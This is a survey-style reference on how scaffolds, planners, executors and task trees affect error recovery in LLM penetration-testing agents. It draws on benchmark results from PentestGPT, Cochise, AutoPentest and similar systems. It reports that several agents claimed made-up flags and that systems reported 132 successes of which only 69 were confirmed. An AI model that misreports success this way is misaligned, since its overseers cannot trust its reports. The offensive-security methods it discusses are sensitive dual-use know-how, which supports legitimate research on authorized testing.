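# Scaffold designs and error recovery in AI penetration-testing agents

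## What does a penetration-testing agent do, and what counts as recovery?

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. NIST, the US standards agency, described the practice in a 2008 guide to security testing. Testers mimic real attacks, often on live systems, and mostly look for combinations of vulnerabilities, because several minor flaws exploited in sequence can give more access than any one alone. The work takes a lot of skilled labour and can break the systems being tested.

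Since 2023, researchers have been trying to give this work to large language models. A penetration-testing agent is a language model plus software that lets it run tools, read the results and choose what to do next, for dozens or sometimes hundreds of steps. In a run that long, at least one step will probably go wrong. Researchers have worked hard on the software to try to help agents continue after an error, and several of their designs raise success rates. It is much harder to tell whether these agents recover from their mistakes or make fewer of them.

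*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into four phases. In reconnaissance, the tester gathers information about the target, such as which machines respond. In enumeration, the tester lists the services those machines run and the possible ways in. Exploitation means using a weakness to gain access. In post-exploitation, the tester uses that access to get more rights on the machine (privilege escalation) or to reach other machines on the same network (lateral movement). NIST instead divides the process into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and acknowledges that many other divisions would also work.

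The loop from attack back to discovery matters more than the number of phases. NIST includes it because a tester who gets into one machine can see things that were invisible from outside. When an attack on one vulnerability proves impossible, NIST advises trying another. Failed attacks are ordinary for human testers, and changing course afterwards is part of the job.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot act on a network by itself. In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore described the target to the model and asked for a next step, which a certified tester carried out in a laboratory network. The tester reported the result back, and the cycle continued until the model solved the machine or got stuck. Testers had to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they were obviously wrong. However, they could adjust an instruction that was wrong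 only because it fitted an older version of a tool, so a person, rather than the model, corrected some of the errors.

In current agents, the model writes some reasoning and proposes an action. Code, rather than a person, then runs the tool and adds the output to the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. The model reads the longer text and proposes the next action. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the field and runs 13 open-source systems side by side, describes this cycle as observe, think, act.

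An agent's attack state is the information and access it has gained so far: hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and failed attempts. Unless the software stores this state elsewhere, the loop keeps it only as text in the context window, among pages of scanner output. In a long attack, the agent may therefore be unable to retrieve a password by step 40 that it found at step 4.

The software that does all this is the scaffold. It gives the model its tools, instructions and memory, and the loop in which it acts. Anthropic uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" for the same thing, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop itself, meaning the code that queries the model, runs the tools it asks for and ends the run. Anthropic also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together,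 so every result in this field reflects both. To isolate the scaffold's effect, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the scaffold, for instance in an ablation, which removes or adds one component. A useful baseline is a plain agent, which is a general coding agent with ordinary tools and no security-specific scaffold.

Many scaffolds have a planner, which decides which task comes next, and an executor, which turns that task into commands and runs them. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind named Cochise. Its planner keeps a written tree of tasks and findings, picks one task, and passes it to the executor with whatever is needed to carry it out, such as a login. The executor tries commands on an attacking machine and sends back a summary. Both parts of Cochise are language models. In some other scaffolds the executor is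 ordinary code, which removes one source of error because a tested program won't get the syntax of its commands wrong.

### Errors, and ways to survive them

An agent makes an execution error when it chooses the right task but gets the command, tool setting or exploit wrong. For example, it might correctly identify that a web form is vulnerable to database injection, then call the testing tool with the wrong syntax. It makes a planning error when it picks a useless task, stays too long on one path, or fails to use what it has found. Deng and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction between Type A and Type B failures, though their Type A also includes cases where the agent lacks the necessary tools or knowledge.

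Execution errors often produce an error message, but planning errors often don't. An agent can be forty steps into an approach that won't work while every tool runs correctly and every output looks normal.

An agent can deal with a possible error in three ways, and preventing it takes the least effort. Happe and Cito prevented some tool mistakes by specifying in the prompt which of two near-identical tools is the stable one and how to separate several targets in a list. With this guidance, the model makes fewer mistakes that it would have to recover from.

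Scripted fallback can also repair an error. When a tool fails, ordinary code tries an alternative without any decision by the model. For example, PentestGPT v2 (Deng et al., 2026) has "skills" that bundle several tools for one purpose, and if the preferred tool fails, the software tries another.

The model can also detect a problem and change course. In one Cochise run, the agent had captured a scrambled password, but both of its cracking programs rejected the format. The original mistake was an execution error, but the planner handled the repair. It recorded the rejection in its tree and added tasks to capture the password again in a usable format and retry. The retry worked and gave the agent a valid login for part of the network.

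Recovery covers the second and third of these ways, in which something notices the error and returns the agent to a path that can reach the goal. Peng and colleagues describe two kinds of feedback that allow this. With execution-level feedback, the executor reads the error, adjusts the command and tries again until it succeeds, finds the task infeasible or hits a retry limit. With planning-level feedback, the planner receives the results and changes the task list. A retry is only an attempt at recovery, so an agent that sends the same broken command six times has reacted to the error but not recovered from it.

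An agent can also fail to notice its error. In tests by Peng and colleagues, 8 of the 13 open-source systems at least once reported a made-up "flag", the secret string that proves a challenge has been solved. If an agent stops there, its own record contains no error to recover from.

An agent may recover because of a scripted fallback, advice in its prompt, or the model's own ability to tell when it is stuck. The difference matters even if the agent gets in either way, because the three should carry over differently to a new target. A scripted fallback covers the failures its author foresaw, and advice in a prompt covers mistakes somebody has already watched a model make. A model that can tell when it is stuck might cope with a failure nobody planned for, which would be the most useful of the three abilities in a long attack on an unfamiliar network.

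### Why a success rate hides the cause

A small model makes the difficulty concrete. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the papers. Suppose an attack needs n steps in a row. Each step fails with probability e, and the agent or its scaffold repairs a failure with probability r. A step then ends the attack only if it fails and nobody repairs it, which has probability e(1 − r). The chance of getting through all n steps is

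(1 − e(1 − r))^n

| Setting | n | e | r | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | about 20% |
| Half as many errors | 10 | 0.15 | 0.5 | about 46% |
| Better repair | 10 | 0.3 | 0.75 | about 46% |
| Half as many steps | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | about 44% |
| No repair at all | 10 | 0.3 | 0 | about 3% |

Without any recovery, the starting agent would almost never finish. But if a new scaffold raises an agent's success rate from 20% to about 45%, we can't tell why from the final rate alone. The scaffold may have halved the errors, halved the share of errors that go unrepaired, or let the model do the same work in half as many steps. The two 46% rows match exactly, and would for any n, because the formula depends on e and r only through the product e(1 − r). To tell those two cases apart, we have to count errors and repairs within the runs.

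Scripted fallback further complicates measuring recovery. Suppose the model alone repairs half of all failures, and a developer adds code that repairs half of them before the model gets involved. The model still fixes half of what is left, so r rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The agent now finishes 46% of the time instead of 20%, though the model is no better at noticing trouble. If the code runs silently inside a tool, a researcher reading the transcript would count fewer errors and might well attribute the improvement to prevention.

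Repeated attempts can produce a gain of the same size without any change to the agent. Many papers report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k independent attempts, or a similar measure. Deng and colleagues (2026) report the best of three trials for machines and hosts. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 49% of the time. Starting over from scratch isn't recovery within an attempt, although it is a good way to break into a test machine.

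The model is crude. It treats steps as independent, when in practice one lost password can spoil everything after it. It allows only one path, while a real network may offer several, and a planning error often consists of choosing the wrong one. It also ignores the time and context window that a real agent uses for each repair. Finally, r depends partly on the target. Happe and Cito point out that a failed exploit can crash the machine under attack, and a slightly wrong password can trigger lock-out rules. After that, even an agent that notices its mistake may be unable to recover.

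### Three test sets that recur

The XBOW benchmark consists of 104 web challenges. Waisman (2024) explains in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that XBOW, a company with an AI security-testing product, gave outside penetration-testing firms a list of vulnerability classes and let them design the challenges, so the challenges were new when they came out. XBOW then published them and asked that nobody train models on them, but the request is not binding. Deng and colleagues (2026) estimate that a typical task takes one to three steps. Peng and colleagues warn that such puzzles, each a single service in a single container, cannot support conclusions about planning a whole attack.

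The benchmark in the 2023 PentestGPT paper has 13 practice machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub, of which seven are easy, four medium and two hard. Deng and colleagues broke the known solutions into 182 sub-tasks. Three certified testers then attacked the machines independently, and the researchers adjusted the list of sub-tasks where more than one solution worked. An agent can score by taking full control of machines or by completing sub-tasks, so partial progress counts. Solutions to these machines are public, so a model may have been trained on them.

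Even the sub-task scores don't separate the error rate e from the recovery rate r. On the seven easy machines, GPT-4, with a human typing for it, completed 55 of 77 sub-tasks (71%) and finished four machines (57%). If each machine consisted of eleven sub-tasks in strict order, an unrepaired failure rate of 6% per sub-task would lead to about 70% of sub-tasks completed and 51% of machines finished, which is close to the actual results given so few machines. GPT-4 would have that 6% rate if it went wrong on 6% of sub-tasks and never recovered, or if it went wrong on 30% and recovered four times out of five.

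GOAD (Game of Active Directory) is a network of five Windows machines that the security firm Orange Cyberdefense built for practising attacks. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers. OWASP's *Game of Active Directory* entry lists three domains, which are separately administered parts of such a network. Each domain has its own controlling server, two further servers hold databases and web services, and simulated users generate background traffic that an attacker can exploit. GOAD is far smaller than the MHBench networks, which have dozens of hosts, but Deng and colleagues (2026) estimate that a successful attack still requires a chain of five to ten steps across machines. They count how many of the five hosts the agent controls, while Happe and Cito count user accounts, so the two papers' GOAD scores cannot be compared directly.

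## Which errors stop these agents?

Several groups of researchers have read logs of failed attempts and labelled what went wrong. On short web challenges, agents mostly fail because they get a command or a tool setting wrong. When an attack spans several machines, they mostly fail because they work on the wrong thing or lose track of what they already know. The labels are less reliable than the exact percentages make them seem, and the counts leave out errors that agents later fixed.

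### Lost context and the pull of the latest task

The oldest of these counts is now mainly of historical interest. Before building PentestGPT, a scaffold that separates planning from execution, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on the 13 practice machines, with a person typing the commands. They sorted the causes of failure over 195 trials:

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
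|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| False commands | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan results | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not write a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

The totals add up to 285, so a trial can have several causes.

Lost context errors occurred when the record of a test outgrew the context window and the model lost access to earlier results, sometimes including one it needed to understand a later finding. In false command errors, the models often picked a suitable tool but gave it the wrong settings. Occasionally they tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

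Deadlock, where a trial can no longer move forward, is closer to a result than a cause. Deng and colleagues trace much of it to the strong tendency of all three models to focus on the most recent task until they had nothing left to try. An experienced tester instead looks over the whole target and picks the most promising move. A model that focuses on one service while its earlier findings drop out of the context window ends up with no other leads to follow, and such a trial could reasonably count as lost context, deadlock or both.

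The same researchers also listed the steps that were not part of the standard solution. Guessing passwords by brute force was by far the most common, with 235 cases, compared with 81 for trying known vulnerabilities, 51 for database injection and 37 for command injection. The models suggested brute force for almost any service with a login. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, suggested it most often.

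The lack of a working exploit also stopped GPT-4 more often than the other models, and it was the only cause in the table where GPT-4 did worst. GPT-4 completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks, compared with 50 for Bard and 42 for GPT-3.5, so it probably reached the point of needing an exploit more often. This complicates every comparison of failure causes, because agents that get further run into different problems.

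### Work that leads nowhere

Pursuing the wrong service does more harm in a network with dozens of machines. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an agent's effort is wasted in such networks. They did so to motivate their own scaffold, in which the model plans in high-level actions, but their method is more exact than sorting failures by impression.

Researchers worked out by hand how an attack on each of ten emulated networks could succeed. They drew each attack as a graph, where a node is a state the attacker can reach, such as having access to a web server, and an edge is an action that leads from one state to the next. They then wrote a minimal list of commands for the whole route and compared it with the logs of ExpertPromptShell, the best existing system they had tried. In that system, a model writes shell commands under a prompt that a security expert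 helped design. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had five attempts at every network. Across the ten networks, ExpertPromptShell completed only 1% to 30% of the tasks.

Singer and colleagues labelled individual tasks for only the two networks where the agent had done best, because labelling takes a great deal of reading. They modelled one on the network of Equifax, the credit agency that attackers breached in 2017. The other is a chain of machines, each holding a login for another. A task counted as irrelevant if its command and the machine it ran on matched nothing in the reference solution. The researchers then checked by hand that the agent hadn't found another valid route.

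Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the agent's tasks were irrelevant. It guessed passwords, as the 2023 models had, and attacked services that had no weakness to exploit. PentestGPT, which Singer and colleagues also tried, often set about deleting traces of its work from the attacker's own machine. A further 6% to 41% of tasks were relevant but wrongly implemented, with bad settings or broken syntax. (The text of the paper gives that range as a share of relevant tasks, while a figure caption gives it as a share of all tasks. On the caption's reading, wrong commands are a bigger problem.)

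I would not read "irrelevant" as "mistaken", at least not every time.

Singer and colleagues knew where the weaknesses were when they wrote their reference solutions. A human tester without that knowledge would also check some services that turn out to be secure, so the 47% to 90% of tasks off the reference route is better read as an upper limit on wasted work. Even so, an agent with 90% of its tasks off that route has little time left to follow it.

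Wrong commands also hinder agents in a network more than their share of errors suggests. If an exploit against the first web server fails because of a typo, the route wrongly appears closed and the agent never sees the machines behind that server.

Two further problems appeared in the few runs that got past the first machine. ExpertPromptShell with Sonnet 4 often controlled a captured machine by rerunning the exploit for each new command, whereas a human team would install a program that keeps a steady connection. Exploits don't work every time, so failures become more likely as the chain gets longer. If each link worked 90% of the time, a command that passed through four links would arrive about 66% of the time. The agent also used ordinary remote logins, which worked in the chain of machines but failed in other networks, where firewalls blocked them.

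The other problem was an overlong context. In one run the agent issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of text, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think this clutter probably made it harder for the model to keep to a plan, although the logs alone can't prove it. They didn't see this problem in PentestGPT because it gave up after six commands at most.

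### Short tasks and long tasks

Deng and colleagues (2026) directly compared failures on short and long tasks. They read 200 logs of failed attempts, 40 from each of five systems, across the XBOW web challenges, the 13 practice machines and the GOAD network. They classified a failure as Type A, a capability gap, if the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out. They classified it as Type B, a complexity barrier, if earlier successes in the same run showed that the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed, but it could not find its way through the attack.

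| Type | Failure | Share of the 200 logs |
|---|---|---|
| A (42%) | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B (58%) | Forgotten context | 18% |
| B | Premature commitment to one path | 16% |
| B | Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| B | Failure to link the steps of an attack | 12% |

An agent that poorly balances gathering information with attacking usually keeps gathering information and never attacks, rather than committing to an attack too early. An agent that fails to link its steps completes individual stages but loses what it needs for the next one.

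Type A errors caused 68% of the failures on XBOW, where tasks are short, while Type B errors caused 79% on GOAD, where attacks are longer. This makes sense because a three-step task gives an agent few chances to forget a password or spend hours on the wrong machine. The overall split of 42% Type A to 58% Type B therefore depends heavily on the mix of targets. A sample with more web challenges would have made tool problems look like the main obstacle.

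To check whether better tools reduce Type A failures, Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT documentation and usage instructions for tools. Its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%, a substantial gain for such a simple change. The documentation most likely helped by preventing errors, but the model may also have used it to correct failed commands, and we can't tell from the completion rate alone.

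The gain is small compared with the number of failures that the classification attributes to tools. PentestGPT failed 73% of the challenges before the change and 62% after it, so the documentation removed about 15% of its failures. If 68% of its original failures were Type A, as in the sample across all five systems, the documentation would have fixed only slightly more than a fifth of those. Some of the remaining Type A failures may have occurred because the agent lacked a tool, not because it lacked instructions for one. The test shows that documentation can fix some Type A failures, but leaves open whether it can fix most of them.

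The evidence for the other half of the classification is coarse but supports it. In the later tests of PentestGPT v2, which adds search rules among other things, adding only a new tool layer did not change the number of captured GOAD hosts, which stayed at two.

### One failure, several labels

All three analyses find that agents choose suitable tools but misuse them, and stay too long on unproductive paths. The analyses differ more in how they separate one type of error from another.

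Suppose an agent finds a password, loses it among pages of scanner output, and later starts guessing passwords for the same machine. Under the 2023 scheme, this is lost context. Singer and colleagues would probably mark the guessing as an irrelevant task, because it isn't in the reference solution. Deng and colleagues (2026) would call it forgotten context, a Type B failure of planning and state management. Under the definitions used here, it is a planning error, because the agent fails to use what it has found. So a fall in "context loss" in one study and a fall in "irrelevant tasks" in another could describe the same improvement.

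Labelling the failures also involves a good deal of judgement. In the 2026 study of 200 logs, two researchers labelled the failures independently and settled their differences by discussion, but they don't report how often they had agreed beforehand. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does report this figure. The researchers tested PentestGPT, a hacking-competition agent named EnIGMA, and a program named PentestAgent (not the one in the 200 logs) on 20 tasks, each of which named a publicly known vulnerability to exploit. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as the models, 291 of 360 runs failed, and the researchers labelled each failed run with every cause that applied from a list of nine.

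Two of Yu and colleagues first labelled the same 60 runs separately. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.90 for attacking the wrong component or entry point, which is fairly easy to check, but only 0.59 for failing to turn a known vulnerability into a working procedure. The second error was also the most common cause of failure they found, present in 81% of failed runs.

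Their figures also cast doubt on any neat division into two types. Failed runs had an average of about 4.4 of the nine causes. In 81% of failed runs, the agent did not build a working procedure, and in 67% it repeated an action or assumption that the same run had already shown to be wrong. At least 47% of failed runs must therefore combine something like a Type A problem with a failure to change course, and a coder who can choose only one label must decide which of the two ended the attempt.

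That 67% is the most direct evidence in these studies that agents recover badly from errors. In one run, EnIGMA tried to edit a script, received a message saying the edit had failed and should not be repeated, and later made the same edit again. Three quarters of the runs that drifted from the assigned attack also repeated something that had already failed.

Yu and colleagues also coded a problem that has no separate category in the earlier schemes. In half of the failed runs, the agent applied the wrong test of success or accepted weak evidence that it had succeeded. The systems reported 132 successes, but the researchers confirmed only 69 when they checked the logs.

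### Errors that agents repair

Studies of failed runs share a more basic limit, which is that they show only the errors an agent did not recover from. An error can be common among these either because the agent makes it often or because it seldom fixes it. Suppose that agents make 100 syntax errors and fix 90 of them, and lose a password 10 times and never find it again. Each problem is left unfixed ten times, so a list of what ended the attempts could show the two as equally serious, even though the agents recovered from 90% of the syntax errors and none of the lost passwords.

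In the previous section's model, such a list reflects e(1 − r), not e or r separately. The task-by-task count in *Incalmo* comes closer to separating the two because it includes wrong commands whether or not they ended the attempt, but Singer and colleagues don't report how many the agent later corrected.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, PentestGPT with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 4 of 60 runs, and 29 of the failed runs contained repeated mistakes. With GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 15 of 60, but the number of failed runs with repeated mistakes rose to 37. The newer model may have made fewer errors, or it may have recovered better in the successful runs while getting stuck more visibly in the others. The researchers coded causes only for the failures, so finding out would require counting errors and repairs in the successful runs too.

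*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on general terminal tasks. These agents work in a loop of commands and results similar to that of penetration-testing agents. Of the runs, 610 succeeded, and in 71% of those the agent had recovered from at least one error. A study of failed runs alone would have missed these recoveries. The rate may well differ for penetration testing, because a failed exploit can crash its target, while a coding mistake usually leaves the files there to fix.

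Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, and in only 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible. Timing, rather than attentiveness, probably explains part of this gap. Zhao and colleagues marked, with hindsight, the step after which a failed run never got back on course. The median was around step 12, while the first visible sign of error came at a median of about step 16, so in many failed runs the agent may have had nothing to respond to until it was too late.

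## What does separating planning from execution change?

A model that focuses too narrowly on its latest task needs a reliable list of the alternatives. PentestGPT, which Deng and colleagues built in 2023, maintains this list by using one model session to keep the plan and another to write the commands. GPT-4 broke into more machines with this scaffold than without it. The division is now common, and 14 of the 15 multi-agent systems that Peng and colleagues list have a dedicated planner.

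It is less clear that the split helps agents recover from errors. A planner can only switch to a better route if it receives information that the current one has failed, and in several of these systems that information arrives late or not at all.

### The three modules of PentestGPT

Deng and colleagues took human testing teams as their model. A lead tester keeps an overview and hands out tasks, and junior testers carry them out without knowing the whole picture. PentestGPT has three modules, each with its own conversation with the language model. (PentestGPT v2 and a 2026 version with a database share the name but work differently.)

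The Reasoning Module is the planner. It keeps a task tree, written as a nested list in ordinary language. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, and each node has attributes, such as a status or a finding. Nodes near the top are broad goals, like testing the web service, and the leaves are tasks small enough to carry out.

The Generation Module does the junior tester's job. It starts a fresh session for each task, which keeps the rest of the attack out of its context. It first expands the task into detailed steps based on the available tools, then turns each step into a command or instructions for a graphical program.

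The Parsing Module condenses scanner output, web pages and source code before the other modules read them. A person runs the commands, as in the tests of the models alone, and can also question the Reasoning Module about its plan or correct the tree by hand.

### One update of the task tree

Deng and colleagues give an example tree for a machine with three open services: file transfer, remote login and a website. Suppose that PentestGPT has just tried to guess passwords for the remote login, without success. The tree then changes like this:

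| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for open services | Completed | Completed |
| File transfer: log in anonymously and upload a file | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Remote login: guess passwords | In progress | Failed |
| Website: look for a hidden admin page | To do | Chosen next |
| Website: test for injection | To do | To do |

First, the Parsing Module condenses the output of the failed attempt. The Reasoning Module then rewrites the tree, marking the password task as failed. A check then tests whether only leaves have changed. A single task should affect only its own entry, so a wider change is probably a hallucination, and the model must redo the update. Finally, the Reasoning Module lists the open tasks, estimates which is most likely to lead to a break-in, and passes it to a new Generation session.

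The tree could help with recovery because it still lists the two website tasks when the password guessing fails, however much scanner output has piled up. In an ordinary chat, the model would have to find them in the earlier conversation. The ranking step also makes the model compare its options instead of continuing with the last one.

The other parts mostly prevent errors. The check on leaves keeps invented changes out of the record. The fresh session and the two-step expansion should produce better commands, and condensing the output leaves less text to misread.

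However, the tree uses "failed" both when a service is secure and when a command was mistyped, so an execution error can still make a viable attack route look unworkable. A new Generation session also has no record of the previous session's mistake unless the planner passes it on.

### What PentestGPT gained, and from which part

On the benchmark of 13 practice machines, PentestGPT with GPT-4 solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone solved four easy machines and one medium. Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT completed 228.6% more sub-tasks than plain GPT-3.5 and 58.6% more than plain GPT-4. The larger figure seems to compare a scaffold running on GPT-4 with a weaker model, so it is weak evidence of the scaffold's effect. With GPT-3.5, PentestGPT solved only two machines, both easy.

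Deng and colleagues' design brought no real gain on the hard machines, which often require a tester to modify an existing tool or script. They point out that the design adds nothing to what the model knows about vulnerabilities.

One example of the intended behaviour comes from Hackable II, a practice machine with a file-transfer service that accepts uploads and a website that displays the same files. An attacker needs to use both. GPT-4 alone found the upload weakness but never connected it to the website. PentestGPT moved back and forth between the two services, found that the files were identical, and got in. However, it kept some earlier behaviours, such as always trying to guess passwords for remote login.

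These results are from 2023, and the exact numbers need some caution because the paper's totals don't all agree. Plain GPT-3.5 completed 42 sub-tasks, so a gain of 228.6% means 138. If 138 is also 58.6% more than plain GPT-4 completed, then GPT-4 must have completed 87, but the main results table lists 95, which would make the gain about 45%. Another passage gives the gain over GPT-4 as 111%, or 57 sub-tasks against 27. That comparison may cover only medium-difficulty machines, which the sentence mentions first, but the table lists 30 sub-tasks for GPT-4 on those machines.

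The reported number of live targets solved also varies. Deng and colleagues tested PentestGPT on ten HackTheBox machines that were active at the time. The number solved is four in the introduction, five in the discussion of results, and six in a table's total row, though the table's individual rows show five. PentestGPT had five attempts at each machine, which counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. It succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts.

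Deng and colleagues also ran an ablation with GPT-4, and its results are more informative than any of these totals. PentestGPT did only slightly worse without the Parsing Module. It completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full system without the Reasoning Module, fewer than plain GPT-4. It did slightly better than plain GPT-4 without the Generation Module.

The task tree alone does not explain the gain over plain GPT-4. The version without the Generation Module still had the tree, but nearly all of the gain disappeared. This suggests that the tree alone is not enough to get an agent out of dead ends.

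The poor result without the Reasoning Module also exaggerates the tree's contribution. Deng and colleagues think that without a separate planner, the Generation Module's long, detailed instructions cluttered the conversation. The modules seem to help mainly when used together, with the plan and the details of each command in separate contexts. This separation could improve recovery, because the planner's context still contains the alternatives, or it could prevent errors by producing better commands. We can't tell which from the number of completed sub-tasks alone.

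### How much did the person recover?

A person ran every command, which makes it harder to credit the scaffold with recovery. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) describes a public demonstration in which PentestGPT's developer used the system to break into a HackTheBox machine. The developer noticed at least one error, a tool failure, and worked out without the model's help that a firewall was causing it. The developer also chose which part of the output to paste in, read an exploit and wrote a script from it.

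Isozaki and colleagues then retested PentestGPT with newer models and stricter rules for the person. They used 13 VulnHub machines, divided into 152 sub-tasks, and allowed five attempts for most steps. GPT-4o completed 52 sub-tasks and Llama 3.1-405B completed 65. Neither model took full control of any machine without failing a step. When a model failed, the researchers gave it the solution and moved on to the next sub-task, so the scores measure how well it handled individual steps, not whether it could have recovered by itself. The retest had no plain-model baseline, so it could not measure how much the split helped.

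It does show that the tree could fail at its main purpose. In the version Isozaki and colleagues tested, each module saw only the last five exchanges. On one machine, GPT-4o obtained a login for the remote-access service after it had forgotten that the service existed. The tree was also only text that the model rewrote, with no data structure behind it, so any rewrite could drop an old branch.

The problem persisted with a stronger model. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran the original three-module design with Kimi K2.5, a much newer open-weight model, and a person who only executed commands. On two machines, the system stalled after 7 to 9 of 14 sub-tasks. In all three stalled runs, it kept trying variations of a tactic that wasn't working, even though it had the task tree.

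### AutoPentest and the worker that never reports back

Later researchers kept the idea of an explicit plan. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) lists AutoPentester and PenHeal among the systems that use a variant of the task tree, and VulnBot as using a graph of tasks instead. *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) describes a separate system, built on GPT-4o, that also took over execution from the person, who could still veto dangerous commands but rarely did.

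In AutoPentest, ordinary code first scans the target. A planner drafts a list of steps, a supervisor assigns the next step to one of eight specialised workers, and the worker runs tools until it judges the task finished or too difficult. The planner then revises the plan, even if the worker stopped without finishing. In principle, this design is good for error recovery because every failed step leads to a new decision.

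Henke tested AutoPentest in June 2024 on three HackTheBox machines released after GPT-4o's training cutoff. AutoPentest had two hours per machine, and Henke counted the sub-tasks completed in the best run. For comparison, a person pasted commands and results between a terminal and ChatGPT-4o under the same time limit.

| Machine | Sub-tasks | ChatGPT-4o by hand | AutoPentest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devvortex | 26 | 4 | 4 |
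| Broker | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Codify | 27 | 6 | 7 |

AutoPentest completed 13 of 63 sub-tasks and a person using ChatGPT manually completed 12, which is no meaningful difference. In these tests, software could replace the person at the keyboard without a loss in performance. AutoPentest also had web search, a browser and a library of security documents, so any benefit may not have come from the planner alone.

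In the logs, workers sometimes repeated the same task over and over without reporting back, which helps explain why replanning did so little. The planner only runs again after a worker stops, so it could not change course in those cases. One such run cost $41.10, out of $96.20 for all ten. Very rarely, a worker hit its limit of 100 iterations or crashed, and its observations were lost to the other agents.

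Many failures also happened during execution. AutoPentest often identified the correct next step but couldn't carry out the exploit. Another planner wouldn't have fixed that unless it could give the worker a diagnosis of the error.

### Two levels of repair in Cochise

The best evidence on how a planner handles an executor's failures comes from the 2025 version of Cochise. Happe and Cito used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o as the executor. They ran Cochise on GOAD six times, for two hours each time.

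On average, 35.9% of commands were invalid, yet every run captured at least one user account. The planner's tasks averaged between four and five commands each. If errors were independent, a five-command task would have no invalid commands only about 11% of the time. Errors probably cluster around difficult tools, so the real figure was likely higher, but many tasks must still have required some error recovery.

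Most of that repair happened inside the executor, which had up to ten rounds per task. When a tool returned a clear error message, GPT-4o usually corrected the command, and it installed missing programs. In one case, it kept using the wrong option to name the target of a directory search tool, but by luck that option printed the tool's help page, which gave the correct one.

Unclear error messages were a bigger problem. Many security tools report a network error when the real cause is a wrong password, so the executor tried to fix network problems that didn't exist.

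If the executor couldn't fix a failure, it passed a description to the planner, and o1 could often suggest an alternative. In this version, the planner received the full list of commands and their output along with the executor's summary. It could therefore distinguish a closed attack route from a wrong command, which isn't possible with a task tree that only marks the task "failed".

This second level of repair was expensive. The planner accounted for about 94% of the cost, so Happe and Cito recommend giving the executor more rounds to fix its own commands before it returns the problem to the planner.

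The split also created new errors. The planner sometimes told the executor to crack a password hash but left out the hash, so the executor had to search the attacking machine for a saved copy or capture it again. A single agent might already have had the hash in its context. The executor also lost its memory after each task, so it had to keep relearning the correct syntax for the same tools. Peng and colleagues describe information loss between agents as a general drawback of such designs and think that summaries may make it worse.

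The tree also didn't stop the planner from fixating. At least once in each of the six runs, the planner issued essentially the same task repeatedly, typically more than five times in a row. The runs ended with an average of 6.5 promising leads noted in the tree but not followed up, so keeping untried branches visible isn't enough to make a model switch.

The planner's model mattered too. In early tests, Happe and Cito used GPT-4o instead of o1 to update the tree, and multi-step attacks stopped working. The architecture was the same, so much of the ability to plan and replan must have come from the model.

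### A simpler harness with stronger models

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, turned this prototype into a reference scaffold of 630 lines of code. They observe that research on autonomous penetration testing has moved from complex harnesses to simpler ones with more capable models. By their count, the core code of three other systems is 3 to 15 times as long, although line counts are a rough measure of complexity.

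The planner still keeps a task tree, but the scaffold creates a new executor for each task and discards it afterwards. This keeps each executor's context short and prevents one executor's confused reasoning or outdated observations from misleading the next. However, discarding an executor doesn't undo what it did to the target, such as locking an account.

Both parts can add findings and captured accounts to a shared store. After each task, the planner now reads a summary and the contents of that store instead of the full record of commands. This saves money, but if the summary leaves out why a command failed, the planner has less information than it did in 2025.

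Happe and Cito ran this version on GOAD five times with Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. In every run, the agent took over at least one of the network's three domains, and with each model it took over all three in three of the five runs.

| Version and model | Accounts captured per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, o1 with GPT-4o | about 0.9 | $17.47 |
| 2026, Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | $0.11 |
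| 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8 | $0.74 |

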